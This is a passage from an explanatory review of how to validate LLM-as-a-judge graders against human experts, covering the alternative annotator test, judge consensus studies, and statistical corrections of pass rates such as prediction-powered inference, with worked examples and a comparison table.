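The human marks used to test an automatic grader can also vary with who gives them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that the organisation eventually loses access to the original experts. A company should keep its experts' marks together with the work they marked, so that it can test a new grader on the same work. A new agent's work will still need new marks.

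### The alternative annotator test

A company still has to decide how closely an LLM judge must match the experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with one another. They haven't carried out this stage of their procedure yet. Under this rule, a weak judge is more likely to pass if fewer experts mark fewer items, because real differences are harder to detect in a small sample.

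Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reverse the burden of proof. A judge passes only if there is good statistical evidence that it can stand in for a person. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, compare how well the judge and that person match the remaining people.
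3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts mark 100 memos, and the test leaves out expert A. The judge matches the other two experts better than A does on 10 memos, A matches them better on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 85% of memos, and A does at least as well as the judge on 90%, a difference of 5 percentage points. With an allowance of 20 points, the evidence is strong enough for the judge to succeed against A (t = −3.0, p ≈ 0.002). With an allowance of 10 points, the evidence is too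 weak (t = −1.0, p ≈ 0.16).

The allowance can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd-workers, presumably because experts are the most expensive, so the test is most lenient for expert work, where mistakes may also matter most. That leniency may be reasonable for labelling research data, but a company that uses an automatic judge to approve payments could choose a much smaller allowance.

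The original experiments used six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt, but the results varied between criteria. For images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

The test requires the same people to mark many of the same items, which is often impractical with busy professionals. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each item, replaces one with the judge's mark, and measures how much the three marks agree before and after. By default, a judge passes if there is good evidence that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

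One study tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, 11 of which didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). That number rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, though choosing the prompt after seeing the results probably overstates their performance. Results varied greatly by task, with every judge passing at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews and none passing on the persuasion dataset.

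Omar and colleagues used a dataset of photographs with known labels to check whether models that pass the test are also accurate. Individual people label these photographs correctly 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is a good sign for the test, though professional work rarely has answers as clear as the object in a photograph.

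Passing the test means little if the human reviewers barely agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale similar to kappa. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. No such test can detect a bias that the judge shares with the human reviewers.

### When judges agree with one another

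Comparing several model judges and treating their agreement as a sign of quality would be much cheaper. Han and Kim tested this idea in the October 2026 experiment described two sections earlier, in which a model rewrote the rubric wording that judges disagreed on most. They used three datasets with existing human marks: news summaries, medical answers from *HealthBench*, and chatbot conversations.

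The editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote 23 of the 75 sub-criteria, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human marks. The five judges then scored new items with the original and revised rubrics, which changed their agreement as follows:

| Dataset | Judges with one another | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical answers | −0.012 | −0.023 |
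| Chatbot conversations | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the first increase met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, which required a gain of at least 0.05. None of the changes in agreement with people was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For news summaries, the plausible range runs from −0.037 to +0.021, so the rewriting helped slightly at most.

As a control, the editor also rewrote 23 sub-criteria chosen at random from the rest. This barely changed how often the judges agreed with one another on news summaries, so targeting the disputed wording mattered. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more when they used the control rubric than when they used the targeted one, though chance could explain those differences. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreements to find unclear wording, and using human marks or the original instructions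 to decide what it should mean.

The experiment was also meant to move suitable sub-criteria into code. The editor could choose among four simple text checkers, for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with a source, but it matched none of the 75 sub-criteria to any of them. This shows that checks for surface faults had little relevance to these rubrics, but not whether code would have improved the grading.

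In a trial with invented items, two automatic judges made the same mistake. One medical criterion is met only if the answer asks no follow-up questions. The researchers tested it with an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, but then returned the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed it. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they had written the answer to fail.

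Mukherjee and colleagues studied consensus on a larger scale in June 2026, with 42 judges and answers in Indian languages. Their most useful comparison covers 1,182 answers, each marked by five judges and three people. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Judge and judge | Person and person | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
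| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level, compared with 88% on task quality. Measuring only the judges' agreement with one another would not have shown that they were applying a different standard from people.

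Averaging the scores of several AI judges brought them closer to human ratings, but not always as close as another person's. For linguistic acceptability, a single judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's, compared with 0.38 for all five judges together and 0.43 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of one additional person on both subjective criteria. On task quality, two judges were enough to match an additional person. The five judges included GPT-4 and Grok 4, so newer models may do better, but agreement among them wouldn't show that they do.

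### Correcting a pass rate

A company that has measured its grader's errors can correct for them when it estimates how much of an agent's work is good. It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of good work that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

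true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 60 of 100 memos are good. It passes 54 of the good memos and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 66%. The formula gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. Without the correction, this grader overstates the share of good memos when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%.

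The correction can fail when the agent changes. Suppose a new agent also gets 60% of its memos right, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so specificity falls to 0.50. Out of 100 memos, the grader now passes 54 good ones and 20 bad ones, or 74%. The old correction gives (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 73%. The company would wrongly conclude that the new agent is 13 points better.

Another method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced as prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The grader marks all the work, experts mark a random sample of it, and the average difference between them on that sample corrects the overall figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a version for pass rates, which amounts to:

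estimated pass rate = grader's rate on all work − (grader's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader passes 74% of 10,000 memos, and in a random sample of 100 it passes 75 while experts pass 61. The estimated expert pass rate for all the memos is then 74% − (75% − 61%) = 60%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this method, prediction-powered inference, stays valid even if the automatic scores are poor, but poor scores don't make the estimate more precise.

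The experts' marks also give an estimate by themselves, so the grader is worth using only if it reduces the uncertainty. Here are the approximate 95% margins of error when 60% of the work is good, experts mark 100 randomly chosen memos, and the grader marks a very large number:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' marks alone | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
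| Correction formula | ±12.1 points | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.2 points | ±4.4 points |

With the weaker grader, the correction formula is less precise than the experts' 100 marks alone, and prediction-powered inference is only slightly more precise. With the stronger grader, either method roughly halves the margin of error. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons and found none good enough for the formula to be more precise than human marks alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

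Reusing old expert marks saves money, but each method then depends on a different assumption. The correction formula assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error hasn't changed, and this error usually depends on how much of the work is good. If a new agent gets 90% of its memos right and the weaker grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the grader passes 84%. The formula correctly gives 90%, but prediction-powered inference subtracts the old average error of 6 points and gives 78%. A fresh expert sample avoids both assumptions if it is random and the experts mark it carefully.

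### Ranking, estimating and approving

Whether a grader is good enough depends on what it is used for. Being equally generous to every agent doesn't distort a ranking (see the first section), but errors that favour one agent over another do.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example using multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

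Using separate expert samples for the two models with a refined form of prediction-powered inference again put Gemma ahead. But the estimated leads were 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when these differ clearly between the models or the judge is poor.

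A judge's errors can differ even between two versions of the same product. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an invented student project with a mode that makes a chatbot write more plainly. The judge gives higher scores to long answers, and the new mode shortens them, so the scores show no improvement. The student then marks 15 random answers from each version without knowing which is which, and correcting the judge's scores with these marks shows that the mode helps. Such a small sample was enough in this example, but it would often leave too much uncertainty.

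Approving a single piece of work is harder because correcting an average can't show which verdicts are wrong. In the first example, the formula correctly reduces the pass rate from 66% to 60%, but 12 of the 66 memos that passed are still bad. If the company pays every invoice whose memo passes, 18% of those payments will rest on bad memos. To approve individual memos, the company should measure how often a pass is wrong on the kind of work it receives, especially for criteria where one mistake is expensive.

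### Agreement figures compared

The table collects results from studies in this and earlier sections. A dash means that there is no directly comparable human figure here.

| Study | What the grader judged | Measure | Grader and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better | Agreement, with half credit for some ties | 66% | 71% |
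| Baig, Joren and Benton | Which research proposal is better | Experts' choices matched | 60% | 77% (estimate) |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Criteria in law and finance | Kappa | about 0.60 | 0.589 |
| Chen and colleagues | Criteria in Chinese law | Kappa | 0.589 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Medical work, across ten studies | Median kappa | 0.78 | – |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Single steps by agents | Agreement | 81.6% | 89.1% |
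| Qian and colleagues | Whether sources support legal claims | Agreement on four labels | 45.8% | 88.5% |
| Im | Compliance with a customer-service policy | Agreement | 65% | 74% |
| Zhao, Xu and colleagues | Whether a decision is fully justified | Kappa | 0.739 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Business reports | Correlation | 0.858 | 0.831 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Linguistic acceptability | Correlation | 0.207 | 0.357 |
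| METR | Code changes | Difference in pass rates | Tests 24 points higher | – |

Percentages, kappas and correlations measure different things, so the column can't be used to rank the graders. Even the percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing would produce different rates of agreement with two options, three step labels or four citation labels.

Some rows also compare the grader and the people on unequal terms. Lin and colleagues compared their grader with an average of experts, and Qian and colleagues counted only claims on which both people agreed. The annotators in *AgentProcessBench* saw labels suggested by models, and the reviewers in the study by Zhao, Xu and colleagues had the answer key.

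METR's figure differs most from the others because it compares overall pass rates rather than verdicts on the same changes. Two graders could each pass half of the changes and still disagree on every one.
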